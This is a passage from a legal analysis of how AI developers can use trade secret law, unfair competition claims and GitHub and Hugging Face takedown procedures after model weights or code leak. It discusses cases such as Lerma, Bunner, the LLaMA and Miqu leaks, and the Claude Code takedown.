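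### When posting destroys the secret

The least favorable ruling for developers is *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma* (1995), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia. A former Scientologist had attached 69 pages of the church's confidential teachings to an affidavit in a California lawsuit. The court file stayed open to the public for 28 months, although church members signed it out and held it all day so nobody else could read it. Another former member, Arnaldo Lerma, then posted the pages on the internet. *The Washington Post* got a copy from the court clerk and quoted 46 words in an article about the dispute.

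Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that the pages had stopped being trade secrets before the *Post* acquired them. The open court file was one reason, but she attached "even more significance" to the internet posting, which happened more than ten days before she ordered Lerma to stop. A trade secret on the internet, she wrote, is "effectively part of the public domain, impossible to retrieve". Taken literally, this would mean that weights lose protection as soon as anyone uploads them. But the court file alone would have justified the result, so the case is weak authority for such a strict rule.

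The California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association, Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004) gives a more useful test. A program called DeCSS, which unscrambled DVDs, appeared online on 6 October 1999. The industry's lawyers learned of it on 25 October and sent 66 demands for removal between 4 and 23 November. About 25 of the sites came down. The association that licensed CSS, the scrambling system, sued on 27 December. By then it had found DeCSS, or links to it, on at least 118 web pages in 11 states and 11 countries. The lawsuit made the problem worse, because programmers responded by handing out disks at the courthouse, printing parts of the code on T-shirts and holding contests for new ways to spread it.

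The trial judge granted a preliminary injunction against posting the program. He worried that a contrary ruling would encourage thieves to publish secrets as quickly and widely as possible. The Court of Appeal reversed, holding that the information was probably no longer secret when the association sued. But it accepted that a secret can survive being posted if the posting is "sufficiently obscure or transient or otherwise limited" that the information doesn't become generally known to potential competitors and others who could profit from it.

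Suppose a researcher uploads a model's weights to a page that few people visit. The host removes the file six hours later, and its records show three downloads, all by people the developer can identify. The weights could well remain a trade secret under this test. LLaMA's weights almost certainly did not, because the torrent and Shawn Presser's download script had been public for about two weeks before Meta's notice to GitHub. Arguing that few people owned computers powerful enough to run the largest version wouldn't help much, because the companies that could profit from it had such computers.

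Rowe wants courts to give owners a better chance of keeping their rights after a trade secret is posted online. She proposes that a court first ask whether the information was a trade secret before the posting. If so, the court would consider how long the information was online, how promptly the owner acted, how widely the information spread, and whether the recipient had reason to know it was a secret. In her example, an employee posts a company's source code on a members-only site. The company has the code removed soon after discovering the post, but a visitor has already copied it and offers the copy for sale at $50. Rowe thinks it would be unfair for the company to lose its rights against that visitor.

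A 2001 Nevada law goes further in the owner's favour. Under that law, posting a trade secret on the internet does not end its protection, as long as the owner gets a court order for its removal reasonably quickly. Rowe considers the law poorly grounded, partly because constitutional and patent law favour the free use of publicly available information. The law also seems to treat information as secret even when thousands of people have it.

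Under either Rowe's test or the one in *Bunner*, quick removal can protect the developer's trade secret claim. If a copyright notice gets a host to take down the weights within hours, the disclosure may be brief enough to preserve the secret, even if a court later decides that the developer never had a copyright. This is less likely to work with a torrent, since other people keep sharing the file after the first poster stops.

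### The first leaker and the later downloader

A person who leaks a trade secret can still be liable after it is published. Brinkema accepted that the original poster may be liable even though the posting ends the secret for everyone else. The Californian judges agreed, citing *Underwater Storage*, a 1966 case in which a company that had misappropriated a secret and later published it could still owe damages. A careless government agency can be liable too. Rowe cites a 2005 appeals decision that let a drug company pursue the US Food and Drug Administration for putting the company's trade secrets on a public website for five months.

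The DTSA gives whistleblowers immunity under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose information in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover an employee who posts the weights on a public website, even to expose wrongdoing.

If a downloader knows that the weights leaked, liability depends on whether the weights are still a trade secret at the time of the download. If they are, acquiring them is enough, even if the downloader never runs the model. Someone who follows a link described as a leak on the first evening could therefore be liable, while someone who follows it a month later, after everyone interested has the file, probably isn't.

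The California Court of Appeal reasoned that knowing a trade secret was stolen can't be enough to make someone liable for passing it on, because when a theft is famous, almost everyone who comes across the information also knows where it came from. Otherwise, members of the public could in theory commit misappropriation by repeating what they had all read in the news. The DVD Copy Control Association couldn't prove when Andrew Bunner had posted DeCSS, so it couldn't show that the information was still secret when he did. An AI developer would face the same problem if the page where someone uploaded its weights had no date.

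Brinkema's opinion is more favorable to downloaders. She wrote that someone who merely downloads information from the internet "cannot be liable for misappropriation", because using the internet involves no misconduct. That is hard to reconcile with the DTSA, which Congress passed 21 years later and which covers knowing acquisition as well as use and disclosure. It also seems inconsistent with her own summary of the law, under which a defendant could be liable for acquiring a secret that he should have known somebody had obtained improperly. A court applying the DTSA to an early download of leaked weights would have good reason not to follow her.

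A downloader who starts out innocent can also become liable later, because liability for use or disclosure under the statute depends on what the person knew or had reason to know at the time of that act. For example, a programmer might find the weights on what looks like an official page and build a product with them. If the model's developer then writes to explain that the weights were leaked, the programmer has reason to know about the breach from then on. Later use can then create liability whether or not copyright protects the weights, but only if they are still a trade secret at that time.

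### Injunctions, damages and seizure

Courts can issue injunctions against actual or threatened misappropriation and can order someone to take steps to protect the secret, which for an uploader could mean deleting the file and taking down the public page. Free speech protections do not necessarily prevent such orders. In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), an earlier ruling in the same dispute, the California Supreme Court held that the constitutional protection of speech extends to computer code but did not bar the injunction against Bunner, because the order's purpose was to protect property, not to suppress his opinions. But the justices assumed for the sake of argument that CSS was still secret, and left the lower court to decide whether it was.

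The injunction failed when the lower court found no evidence that the information was still secret. An order not to disclose something achieves nothing if everyone already has it. A court may still restrain a company that used stolen information to get a head start over its competitors, at least until the advantage is gone. Such an order could help if a rival built a commercial product from leaked weights before they became public, but it would be little use against a hobbyist who reposted them.

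The owner can recover damages even if the information is no longer secret. These cover its actual loss, plus any profit the defendant made that the loss doesn't already reflect. Alternatively, the court can set a reasonable royalty for the unauthorised disclosure or use, which is useful when the leaker earned nothing. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice the award, so a $2 million royalty could become $6 million. The owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the misappropriation, or should have discovered it.

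Few people who leak weights could pay such a sum. In an earlier Scientology case, Judge Ronald Whyte worried that an anonymous or penniless defendant could permanently destroy a valuable secret and leave nobody to hold liable. The judges in *Bunner* shared his concern, but didn't think it allowed them to treat public information as secret.

The DTSA also allows a court to have property seized without warning its holder. This is meant for extraordinary circumstances. The owner must show, among other things, that:

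- an ordinary court order wouldn't work because the holder would evade or ignore it;
- immediate and irreparable injury will follow without a seizure;
- the holder probably took the secret by improper means, or conspired to do so, and actually possesses it;
- the holder would destroy, move or hide the material if warned.

Federal officers carry out the seizure, and the court must hold a hearing within seven days unless the people affected agree to another date. The owner must also provide security in case the seizure proves wrongful. If the seized material is on a storage device, nobody may connect the device to the internet before the hearing without both parties' consent.

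An ex parte seizure order under the Defend Trade Secrets Act could stop a departing engineer who has the weights on a drive at home, but it does very little once the file is online. The owner can't use it against a host that played no part in the theft, because the target must have used or conspired to use improper means. Goldman argues that the procedure is too slow to catch a thief who is already on the way to the airport. Uploading the weights is faster than that trip, since a 14-gigabyte model takes about two minutes over a gigabit connection.

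### Why no takedown procedure exists for trade secrets

Section 512 applies only to copyright. *Proposing A Mechanism for Removing Trade Secrets from the Internet* notes that no statute gives trade secret owners a similar way to request removal. Owners can go to court, but some hesitate for fear that a lawsuit will draw more attention to the secret, as happened with DeCSS.

*Introducing a Takedown for Trade Secrets on the Internet* (Rowe, 2007) proposed that Congress create such a procedure. The host would quickly disable access to the material, which would stay down until a court ruled. This would appeal to developers because they would no longer have to claim a doubtful copyright to get leaked weights removed.

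Companies could also abuse the procedure to remove embarrassing material. A host can often recognise a copied film, but it can't tell from a document whether the information in it is secret, or whether the person who posted it had permission. In *Lerma*, Brinkema called the Religious Technology Center's motives for suing the *Post* "reprehensible", because she concluded that it wanted to stifle criticism. A procedure limited to weights would carry less of this risk, since few people publish weights to criticise a company, but Rowe's proposal wasn't limited in this way.

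A takedown system can develop without its own statute. The legal scholar Goodyear describes how courts created one for trademarks by holding platforms responsible if they knew of specific infringements and did nothing, which gave platforms a reason to act on notices. Trade secret owners can't easily use the same approach, because federal law largely shields platforms from liability in trade secret cases.

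Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects websites from liability for material that other people post. It has an exception for laws "pertaining to intellectual property", so section 230 doesn't block copyright or federal trademark claims. Although trade secrets are usually considered intellectual property, section 2(g) of the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) provides that the Act is not a law "pertaining to intellectual property" for the purposes of any other Act of Congress. A developer therefore can't rely on the exception when it brings a DTSA claim against a host.

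The sentence had a purpose, though it looks like a drafting error. Goldman explains in *New Paper* that the federal appeals court for California and other western states had already read section 230's exception as covering only federal intellectual property laws, so section 230 protected websites there against state trade secret claims. Without section 2(g), the new federal trade secret law would have given owners a way around that protection. More than 200 other federal laws use the term "intellectual property", so Goldman checked how the sentence affected them and found no disasters.

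In *Craft Beer Stellar, LLC v. Glassdoor, Inc.* (2018), the plaintiff claimed that anonymous reviews on a website where employees rate their employers had disclosed its trade secrets. Proskauer's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Claims Subject to CDA Section 230 Immunity* (2018) reports that the plaintiff invoked the intellectual property exception, and that the Massachusetts federal court rejected this argument because of section 2(g). The same reasoning would protect GitHub or Hugging Face if a user uploaded stolen weights, even after the developer had told them about the theft, but not a host that used the weights to build its own service.

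State trade secret claims are less certain outside the western states. Commentators disagree about what the judge in *Craft Beer* thought. Mondaq's *Craft Brewer Failed Attempt to Use Trade Secret Laws* reads the opinion as assuming that section 230 did not block the claim under Massachusetts law. Wilson Sonsini's *Are Trade Secret Takedowns Real or a Myth?* says the judge left that question open because the claim failed anyway. In 2013, a Nevada court held that section 230 blocked a claim under Florida's trade secret law against a message board for sports gamblers. Nevada is in the western circuit, so that ruling doesn't indicate what a court in New York or Boston would do.

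Even where section 230 applies, it may not end a lawsuit early. MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the court described section 230 as a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued, so Meta and TikTok couldn't immediately appeal trial judges' rulings against them on it. A host that loses the argument before a trial judge may have to pay for much of a lawsuit before an appeals court considers it, which gives a developer a little bargaining power.

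Owners sometimes combine trade secret and copyright claims in one notice. In December 2021 the games company Snail accused a rival of building *Myth of Empires* from stolen source code. Snail's notice to Valve, which sold the game online, alleged both "trade secret misappropriation and copyright infringement", and Valve removed the game. The rival went to court to have the notice withdrawn, but the judge denied a preliminary injunction, citing substantial evidence of copying. The law firm Wilson Sonsini thought other owners might adopt the tactic. Snail had a conventional copyright claim, though, because programmers had written its code. A notice about weights would combine a doubtful copyright claim with a trade secret claim that the host could probably ignore.

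### The Chinese ruling on Douyin's model

Chinese unfair competition law can protect an AI model without requiring authorship or, apparently, secrecy. China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) describes the Beijing Intellectual Property Court's ruling for Douyin, in its dispute over a rival app's cartoon effect, as the first in China to protect a model's structure and parameters. The court treated them as "competitive interests" under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law.

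The court concluded from the similarity between the two models that Yiruike, which ran the rival app, had used Douyin's model directly and without permission. According to Wininger, it held that this breached the recognised business ethics of the AI field, disrupted competition and harmed consumers' long-term interests. IP Helpdesk's *Evolving China's Judicial Practice* (2025) adds that Yiruike's effect was a substitute for Douyin's.

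Douyin had asked for damages and an injunction. The March 2025 appeal ruling upheld the lower court's judgment against Yiruike. Wininger does not give the amount of any damages or the terms of any injunction.

The court's reasoning could help a developer after a leak, because it relied on Douyin's investment, the commercial advantage Douyin had gained and Yiruike's unfair use of the model, none of which disappears when the weights become public. A Chinese company that built a competing product from leaked weights might therefore be liable even if the weights were no longer a trade secret. A claim against a student who downloaded the same file to experiment at home would be very different, because she has no competing product and takes no customers from the developer. Against someone who reposts the weights for free, the developer would have to persuade a court that giving a model away was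 unfair competition, which the judgment against Yiruike doesn't settle.

American developers can't count on a similar claim at home. Some states recognise claims for misappropriation or unfair competition, but Chambers warns, in discussing datasets, that federal copyright law may override them. A court could then hold that weights have no copyright but that copyright law still prevents states from protecting them against copying, which would leave a developer with neither a copyright claim nor a state one.

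## How GitHub and Hugging Face handled the notices

Trade secret law gives a developer no quick way to get leaked weights off a website, so removal depends largely on how hosts handle copyright notices. GitHub compares the procedure to passing notes in class. Its policy is that it exercises "little discretion" and leaves the two sides to assess the merits of the claim.

This fits the LLaMA notice, which GitHub processed even though OpSec had not explained why weights should count as a copyrighted work. But GitHub examines some other kinds of claims much more closely. It can also disable thousands of forks that nobody has checked individually.

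### What GitHub checks

GitHub does not act on every notice it receives. In a blog post about *Cox v. Sony*, GitHub wrote that it processes hundreds of takedowns each month but also receives thousands of automated, incomplete or inaccurate notices. It sends some back for correction. For example, a March 2025 notice from Anthropic (2025) about copies of its coding tool, Claude Code, is marked as a revision that GitHub's staff had requested. When GitHub publishes a notice, it blacks out any reported address where it could not determine that there was a violation, which suggests that someone checks the reported pages. Staff can do these checks without deciding whether copyright covers the kind of material in dispute.

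GitHub does much more when someone alleges circumvention, which means getting around a technical lock, such as encryption, on a copyrighted work. The DMCA bans this separately from infringement. The sender must explain what the lock is, how it controls access and how the project defeats it. Engineers and lawyers then review the claim, and if they can't tell whether it is valid, GitHub leaves the project online. GitHub also tries to reach the project's owner before disabling anything, and offers the owner a referral to free independent legal advice if it processes the takedown.

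This review can reverse a takedown. In 2020 the American record industry's trade group asked GitHub to remove youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos. According to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*, GitHub took the project down, then restored it after concluding that the program did not break the ban.

GitHub leaves a project online when a circumvention claim is unclear, but usually takes it down when a copyright claim is unclear. This is probably because section 512 offers a safe harbour for infringement but sets out no removal procedure for circumvention, so GitHub gains less by removing a project before resolving the claim. GitHub has little legal reason to ask its lawyers whether weights are copyrightable. They might have to consider that question if a developer had encrypted its weights and accused a project of breaking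 the encryption, because the ban on circumvention protects only locks on copyrighted works.

GitHub also distinguishes between complaints about a whole repository and complaints about some of its files. It can't disable individual files, so it gives the owner about one business day to delete or change them. An owner who misses that deadline can ask for one more business day. If the owner makes changes and the sender doesn't respond within two weeks, GitHub treats the complaint as withdrawn. When a complaint covers the whole repository, GitHub skips these steps and disables it. Someone who posts only leaked weights would normally get no chance to edit first, while someone who includes them in a larger project might.

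### One notice for a whole fork network

GitHub once automatically disabled every fork of a repository it disabled. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* ended that practice, explaining that forks may differ significantly from the original repository. Copyright owners then had to investigate and name each fork, which is still the general rule. GitHub adds that fork owners may have a different licence or a fair use defence, and that it does not investigate forks itself.

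Naming every fork is difficult when people keep making new ones. If the sender names all the forks that exist when it submits the notice, GitHub acts against the whole network, including any forks made by the time it processes the complaint. Anthropic (2025) did this in a second notice in March 2025, and GitHub disabled 15 repositories.

A network of more than 100 repositories is easier to take down in one respect, because the sender needn't name every fork. GitHub may disable the whole network if the sender swears that they have reviewed a representative number of forks and believe that all or most of the forks infringe to the same extent as the parent. Meta (2023) included this statement in the notice that took down 403 LLaMA repositories. Anthropic's first notice in March 2025 also included it, along with a list of about 190 forks. GitHub disabled 438 repositories, more than half of which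 were not on the list.

The rule doesn't say how many forks make a representative sample, and the standard statement doesn't require the sender to identify the ones it reviewed. The word "most" also means that some forks may not infringe, yet GitHub disables those as well. This matters more for a project that people adapt for their own purposes than for a repository that contains only a leaked file, since people who fork a leaked file usually leave it unchanged.

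In November 2026 GitHub applied the rule to Wand-Enhancer, a program that unlocks the paid features of a tool for cheating in single-player games. The notice listed four files, but GitHub processed it against about 102,000 repositories. This was the largest such takedown that Van der Sar knew of when he wrote *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub*. The previous record he could find was 9,225 repositories, in August 2025. Wand-Enhancer's network was so big partly because its developer told users to fork the project and build their own copy.

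The developer deleted the four files, and the main repository was online when Van der Sar checked, but at least some of the older forks were still disabled. GitHub said it had contacted the owners of some or all of the affected repositories first, but the owner of a forgotten fork is unlikely to respond within a business day. With LLaMA too, the original project may have stayed online while copies of it were disabled.

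The same month, GitHub processed a notice from the games publisher Take-Two against an unofficial project to run *Grand Theft Auto VI* on PCs. GeekRadar's *Why one GTA VI takedown on GitHub covered 3,007 repositories* (2026) reports that Take-Two objected even though users had to supply the game files themselves. Take-Two's complaint resembles Meta's about llama-dl, which gave instructions for getting the weights but didn't contain them. In both cases GitHub acted without deciding whether a project can infringe the copyright in files it doesn't contain.

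The table compares what some of these senders identified with what GitHub counted in the network. The March 2026 figure is the number GitHub disabled before Anthropic narrowed its request.

| Sender and date | What the sender identified | Repositories in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, March 2023 | One repository | 403 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | One repository and about 190 forks | 438 |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | One repository and 96 forks | About 8,100 |
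| Take-Two, November 2026 | One project and more than 2,900 forks | 3,007 |
| Wand-Enhancer notice, November 2026 | Four files | About 102,000 |

### The Claude Code takedown of March 2026

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code, about 500,000 lines according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reports that the code was in a 59.8-megabyte file shipped with version 2.1.88 of the tool. The leak exposed how the program assembles instructions for Anthropic's models and turns a request into a series of actions, but it included no model weights.

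A GitHub user called nirholas posted a copy, and Anthropic sent GitHub a notice late the same day. According to Ars Technica, the notice named that repository and nearly 100 of its forks. GitHub recorded that Anthropic also alleged all or most of the forks infringed to the same extent as the parent repository, so GitHub disabled the whole network of about 8,100 repositories.

Many of the affected repositories were legitimate forks of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that one fork, belonging to a developer known as Theo, contained no leaked code, only a proposed edit to a "skill", a set of instructions for the tool. The leaked copy was apparently in the same network as the official repository, so a statement about forks of the leak also covered forks of the official repository.

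Within hours, Anthropic asked GitHub to limit the removal to the nirholas repository and the 96 forks on its list, and GitHub restored the others. The corrected request excluded nearly 99% of the repositories GitHub had disabled. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code at Anthropic, said the wider removal was "not intentional". His colleague Thariq Shihipar blamed "a communication mistake", according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*.

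Anthropic and GitHub could both have prevented the error. Anthropic made a claim about the forks that was wrong for most of them. GitHub's policy didn't require it to check the claim or to compare the number of forks listed with the size of the network. But a brief look at a random sample would probably have revealed that something was wrong, and a list of 96 forks in a network of 8,100 was a fairly obvious warning.

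The owners got their repositories back quickly because Anthropic changed its request. If Anthropic had ignored their complaints, each owner would have had to go through the counter notice procedure, which few people would do for a fork they rarely use.

The narrower notice did not contain the leak. Copies continued to circulate, and a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to rewrite the core of the program in Python, a different programming language from the original. A Wall Street Journal report quoted on Slashdot describes a programmer who rewrote Claude Code in other languages to keep the information available without risking a takedown. Jin's version, Claw-Code, collected about 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub and was still there a month after the leak, according to Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*. (Despite that title,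 it was one notice that covered about 8,100 repositories.)

No court has considered whether the rewrite infringes. Jenkins thinks it may be a derivative work, which would need Anthropic's permission, but also doubts how much copyright Anthropic has in the original. Claude Code reportedly wrote about 90% of its own code, and after *Thaler v. Perlmutter* a company has to show that people contributed enough for the code to have human authors. The authorship problem that makes copyright in weights uncertain can also affect ordinary program code. GitHub acted on Anthropic's notice without resolving that problem, as it had acted on Meta's.

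Rewriting would not help someone repost leaked weights. Converting a weights file to another format keeps essentially the same numbers, so the developer can still call the result a copy. Training a new model to imitate the leaked one would produce different weights, but it would cost far more than asking a coding tool to rewrite a program.

### What GitHub's statistics measure

GitHub processed 2,661 takedown notices in 2025, which affected 47,228 repositories. TorrentFreak calculates that the number of affected repositories rose by 51.6% from 2024, while the number of notices rose by about a third. The average notice affected about 18 repositories, compared with about ten in 2023.

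These averages depend heavily on a few very large networks. August and November accounted for nearly half of the repositories taken down in 2025, and the August notice that covered 9,225 repositories would alone make up about a fifth of the year's total. Although the number of notices barely changed between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2024, the number of projects taken down rose from 6,358 to 18,472. GitHub's *The nuances and challenges of moderating a code collaboration platform* reports this increase and attributes it largely to one takedown.

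The repository count is therefore a poor measure of how much infringing material GitHub removed. As GeekRadar points out, copying a project without changing a line can add a repository to the network. The count also doesn't measure how many people downloaded or used the material. The Wand-Enhancer notice alone covered more than twice as many repositories as all of GitHub's takedowns in 2025, but this doesn't mean that software piracy more than doubled.

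Very few people contest removals. TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 31,151 GitHub Projects Last Year* reports that in 2024 senders withdrew or users contested only 41 of more than 2,000 notices. As a result, 103 repositories remained online, equal to about 0.3% of the number taken down. Most notices may be justified, but the requirements of a counter notice may also deter people, and many owners of forks have little to lose by giving up. GitHub's totals don't separate notices about weights from notices about code, so it's unclear whether people contest claims over weights more often.

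GitHub also received 645 notices alleging circumvention in 2025, 41% more than in 2024 and about ten times as many as in 2020. These take a lot of work to process because experts review them. Extending that review to every doubtful copyright claim would involve about four times as many notices if GitHub examined all 2,661. Reviewing only claims over unusual material such as weights, or over fork networks with thousands of members, would take much less work.

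### GitHub after *Cox v. Sony*

GitHub joined Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Mozilla and Pinterest in asking the Supreme Court to limit contributory liability to "conscious, culpable conduct that substantially assists the infringement". It argued that if knowing about infringement were enough for liability, platforms might have to remove too much material because of flawed notices. When the Court ruled on 25 March 2026, GitHub said the Court had adopted this standard and called the ruling a landmark victory for developers.

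The Court's test is even more favourable to platforms. A platform that knowingly gives substantial help to infringers would apparently escape contributory liability unless it induced infringement or offered a service tailored to it. This makes it less risky for GitHub to refuse a notice over weights, because GitHub is a general service for sharing code and it would be hard to argue that it is tailored to distributing leaked models. A developer that sued would probably have to rely on direct or vicarious liability, which remain uncertain for hosts, and would still need a copyright in the weights. In its April 2026 *Developer policy update*, GitHub welcomed the legal certainty but announced no change to how it handles notices. TorrentFreak expects the ruling to give GitHub more room to side with developers, but not to transform its policy.

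So far, GitHub's treatment of large fork networks looks the same as it did before the *Cox* ruling. It disabled the 8,100 Claude Code repositories less than a week after the ruling, and the Take-Two and Wand-Enhancer takedowns followed in November. A safe harbour still protects GitHub against every kind of copyright damages claim, whereas *Cox* helps mainly with one. Web Sheriff, the company that sent the Wand-Enhancer notice, warned that it had prepared evidence for legal proceedings that could include GitHub.

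The ruling may matter more for users' accounts. GitHub reviews each case individually before blocking an account because, it says, a developer may fork a popular project that later receives a takedown notice, and losing the account can disrupt every other project the developer maintains. OpSec had asked GitHub to take "appropriate actions" against Presser's account over LLaMA. After *Cox*, GitHub has less reason to fear a contributory infringement claim if it refuses such a request, although the safe harbour still requires a working policy on repeat infringers.

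### Hugging Face's written policy

GitHub blocks ordinary files larger than 100 megabytes, so people who share weights tend to use Hugging Face, which is built to store them. According to ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*, Hugging Face's policy in May 2026 let people complain that material infringed their "intellectual property rights", which cover more than copyright. A developer might therefore try to send a trade secret complaint the same way, though nothing in section 512 would require Hugging Face to act on it.

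Hugging Face says it reviews each notice to make sure it "meets legal requirements and isn't abusive". If the notice passes, Hugging Face informs the uploader and disables the material. The uploader can send a counter notice, which Hugging Face also reviews. The original sender then has 14 US business days, the longest period the statute allows, to take legal action to keep the material offline. Hugging Face's policy sets no deadline for the first removal.

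The check for abuse gives Hugging Face a stated reason to reject a notice from someone who is plainly lying about their rights. It is less clear whether a sincere but doubtful claim to copyright in weights could fail the check. Hugging Face is not known to have refused any notice on the grounds that weights can't be copyrighted.

### Miqu and the early copy of Llama 3.1

A copy of LLaMA on Hugging Face went offline in March 2023 after Meta complained, but there is no public record of Hugging Face removing Miqu, a language model that leaked from the French company Mistral AI in January 2024.

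An anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face without saying where it came from. Its answers resembled those of Mistral's models, and people soon suspected a leak. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an old model. The leaked version was quantised, meaning its weights were stored with less precision to make the file smaller. Mensch did not announce any legal action, but he suggested on the model's Hugging Face page that the uploader might consider attribution.

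Another user then filed a report titled *Ethical issue(s)*, asking for the model to be removed unless the uploader explained its origin within a set time. The user argued that leaving it up would be disrespectful to Mistral and might discourage companies from sharing models. Several people disagreed. One urged Hugging Face to contact Mistral before doing anything, because the company did not seem to mind. Others promised to upload the model again or share it by torrent if it was removed.

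The user had no authority to act for Mistral, so the report was not a takedown notice. But even without a notice, a host can lose the safe harbour if it knows material is infringing and does nothing. Mensch's public confirmation was strong evidence that the uploader had no permission to share the file. If copyright covers weights, Hugging Face took some legal risk by leaving them up. It could argue that Mensch's request for attribution suggested Mistral would tolerate the copy, or that nobody could know whether the weights were protected by copyright.

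Mistral's claim would also have been complicated. Mensch said the company had retrained the model from Llama 2, which Meta had published under a licence. Any copyright Mistral had would cover only what its training added, and Meta might claim the rest. Asking for credit let Mistral avoid an argument about who owned which part of the weights.

Both outcomes are consistent with Hugging Face acting on leaked weights only when a developer asks. This matches its written policy, but two cases are too few to establish a consistent practice.

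A third reported leak adds little evidence about how Hugging Face handles notices. In July 2024, about a day before Meta released Llama 3.1, users of 4chan and Reddit shared a torrent that they said contained its largest version, with 405 billion parameters. The reported size of about 800 gigabytes was plausible, since 405 billion parameters at two bytes each take up 810 gigabytes. Users also shared a link to a copy on Hugging Face. It is not publicly known whether Meta sent a notice about that copy. The question became much less important once Meta released the model, because anyone who accepted the licence could then download the official weights.

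### Meta's notice over modified Llama models

In May 2026 Meta sent a legal notice to the Heretic Free Software Project, which had published modified versions of Llama models. The dispute concerned weights that Meta had released under a licence, not leaked weights. AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that the notice came by email and that Heretic removed the models from every weights repository it controlled. There is no report that Meta also sent a notice to Hugging Face.

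Meta's exact legal claims are not public. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* says they probably concern restrictions in the Llama licence. If so, Meta could argue breach of contract, an argument it lacked against most people who shared the leaked LLaMA. Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta accepts a licence that Meta can terminate if they break its terms, and they must then delete the materials. Meta could make that claim without proving that copyright protects the weights, though Heretic might have argued that federal copyright law overrides some of the terms.

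Writing to the project also had practical advantages. Meta could cover every site where Heretic had posted models with one email, instead of sending each host a notice that identified each copy. Meta also did not need to swear to anything under section 512, and Heretic could not file a counter notice, which would have given Meta a deadline to sue. This approach works only when the developer can find the person responsible and that person is willing to comply. An anonymous uploader, such as the one who posted Miqu, would have been much harder to persuade.

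Heretic complied sarcastically, remarking that Llama trailed 168 models from 23 competitors on a popular leaderboard and mentioning the lawsuits over how Meta had created it. It then opened an official mirror on Codeberg, a code-hosting site based in Germany, and began working on ways to keep its models available without relying on any one provider. The removal covered only Heretic's own repositories, so other people's copies could stay online.

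### Liability for knowingly false notices

Section 512(f) of the Copyright Act is supposed to discourage false claims when hosts leave the merits to the parties. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents in a notice that content is infringing can owe damages and legal fees to the people harmed by its removal, including the host. The same rule applies to an uploader who knowingly and falsely claims in a counter notice that content was removed by mistake. The misrepresentation must also be material, meaning it mattered to the outcome.

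*Leszczynski v. Kitchen Cube*, decided by a federal court in California in April 2025, is a useful comparison. It concerned takedown notices about a cube with hollows of different sizes for measuring ingredients. Tushnet (2025), in *sending DMCA notices about uncopyrightable work might be willful blindness, or not*, describes how the cube's designer had posted files for 3D-printing it under a licence that banned commercial use. He believed several sellers had used the files to make cubes for profit, and he sent notices to Amazon calling himself the "copyright owner of the cube design".

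The US Copyright Office later refused to register the cube because it was a useful article with no separable artistic element, and it refused again when asked to reconsider. Some of the sellers claimed damages under section 512(f), arguing that the designer had lied about having a copyright and that the notices had hurt their sales.

The court held that the Office's refusal did not make his earlier statements knowing misrepresentations. The test is what the sender knew when he submitted the notice, and the statute did not require him to retract it after he learned that he was wrong. His lack of a copyright registration also did not prove that he knew his claim was false, because copyright arises when somebody creates a work.

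But the designer did not win outright. He had told the sellers that intellectual property lawyers had confirmed his claims were valid, but later testified that he had only had "two-minute conversations" with one or more lawyers, whom he had not hired. The court thought a jury could infer that he knew his claim was false or was wilfully blind, meaning he was aware of a high probability that it was false. A jury could also find that he had believed it, so the court left the question for trial.

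On this reasoning, a developer that sends a notice over leaked weights today is fairly safe. While the law is unsettled, it could lose on copyright and still show that it honestly believed its claim. Its position would be worse if its own lawyers had advised it that the weights were almost certainly unprotected before it sent the notices. Such advice is normally confidential, but a developer that cited its lawyers to prove its good faith might have to disclose what they said.

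If a court rules that weights are uncopyrightable, the notices that developers sent before the ruling would not become knowing misrepresentations. The developers would apparently have no duty under section 512(f) to withdraw them, so uploaders who had accepted a removal might have to ask for their files back. Later notices would be riskier for developers, but other judges don't have to follow a trial court's ruling, and a developer could sincerely expect a different court to disagree.

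Vague notices are also hard to prove false. Tushnet points out that the cube's printing files might have been copyrightable even though the cube was not. A developer may likewise own the copyright in code it supplied with a model, even if it has none in the weights. Meta's notice to GitHub claimed rights in "LLaMA" without distinguishing the code from the weights. If an uploader accused Meta of lying about the weights, Meta could answer that it had never specifically claimed them, though that would be less convincing if the notice targeted only a weights file.

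The Claude Code takedown raises a different problem, because Anthropic was mistaken about which repositories contained its code. Section 512(f) punishes only knowing falsehoods, and Anthropic described what happened as a mistake. Gergely Orosz, who writes a technology newsletter, was therefore too broad when he called it illegal to send a takedown notice for something that doesn't infringe copyright. The statement about forks might create more liability in another case, because a sender swears that it has reviewed a representative number of them and must know whether it has reviewed any.

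Even a strong claim may not be worth bringing, because someone who gives away leaked weights loses no revenue when a host removes them. The sellers of the kitchen cube, by contrast, could point to lost sales. The uploader could recover legal fees only by winning, and suing would invite counterclaims from the developer.

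## What a lawsuit over leaked weights would require

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a developer suing anyone over a leak of model weights. Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that no AI company had asked a court for damages or an injunction over its terms of use. A counter notice is most likely to force a developer to decide whether to sue, because the host will put the file back after about two weeks unless the developer does.

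### Two weeks to sue

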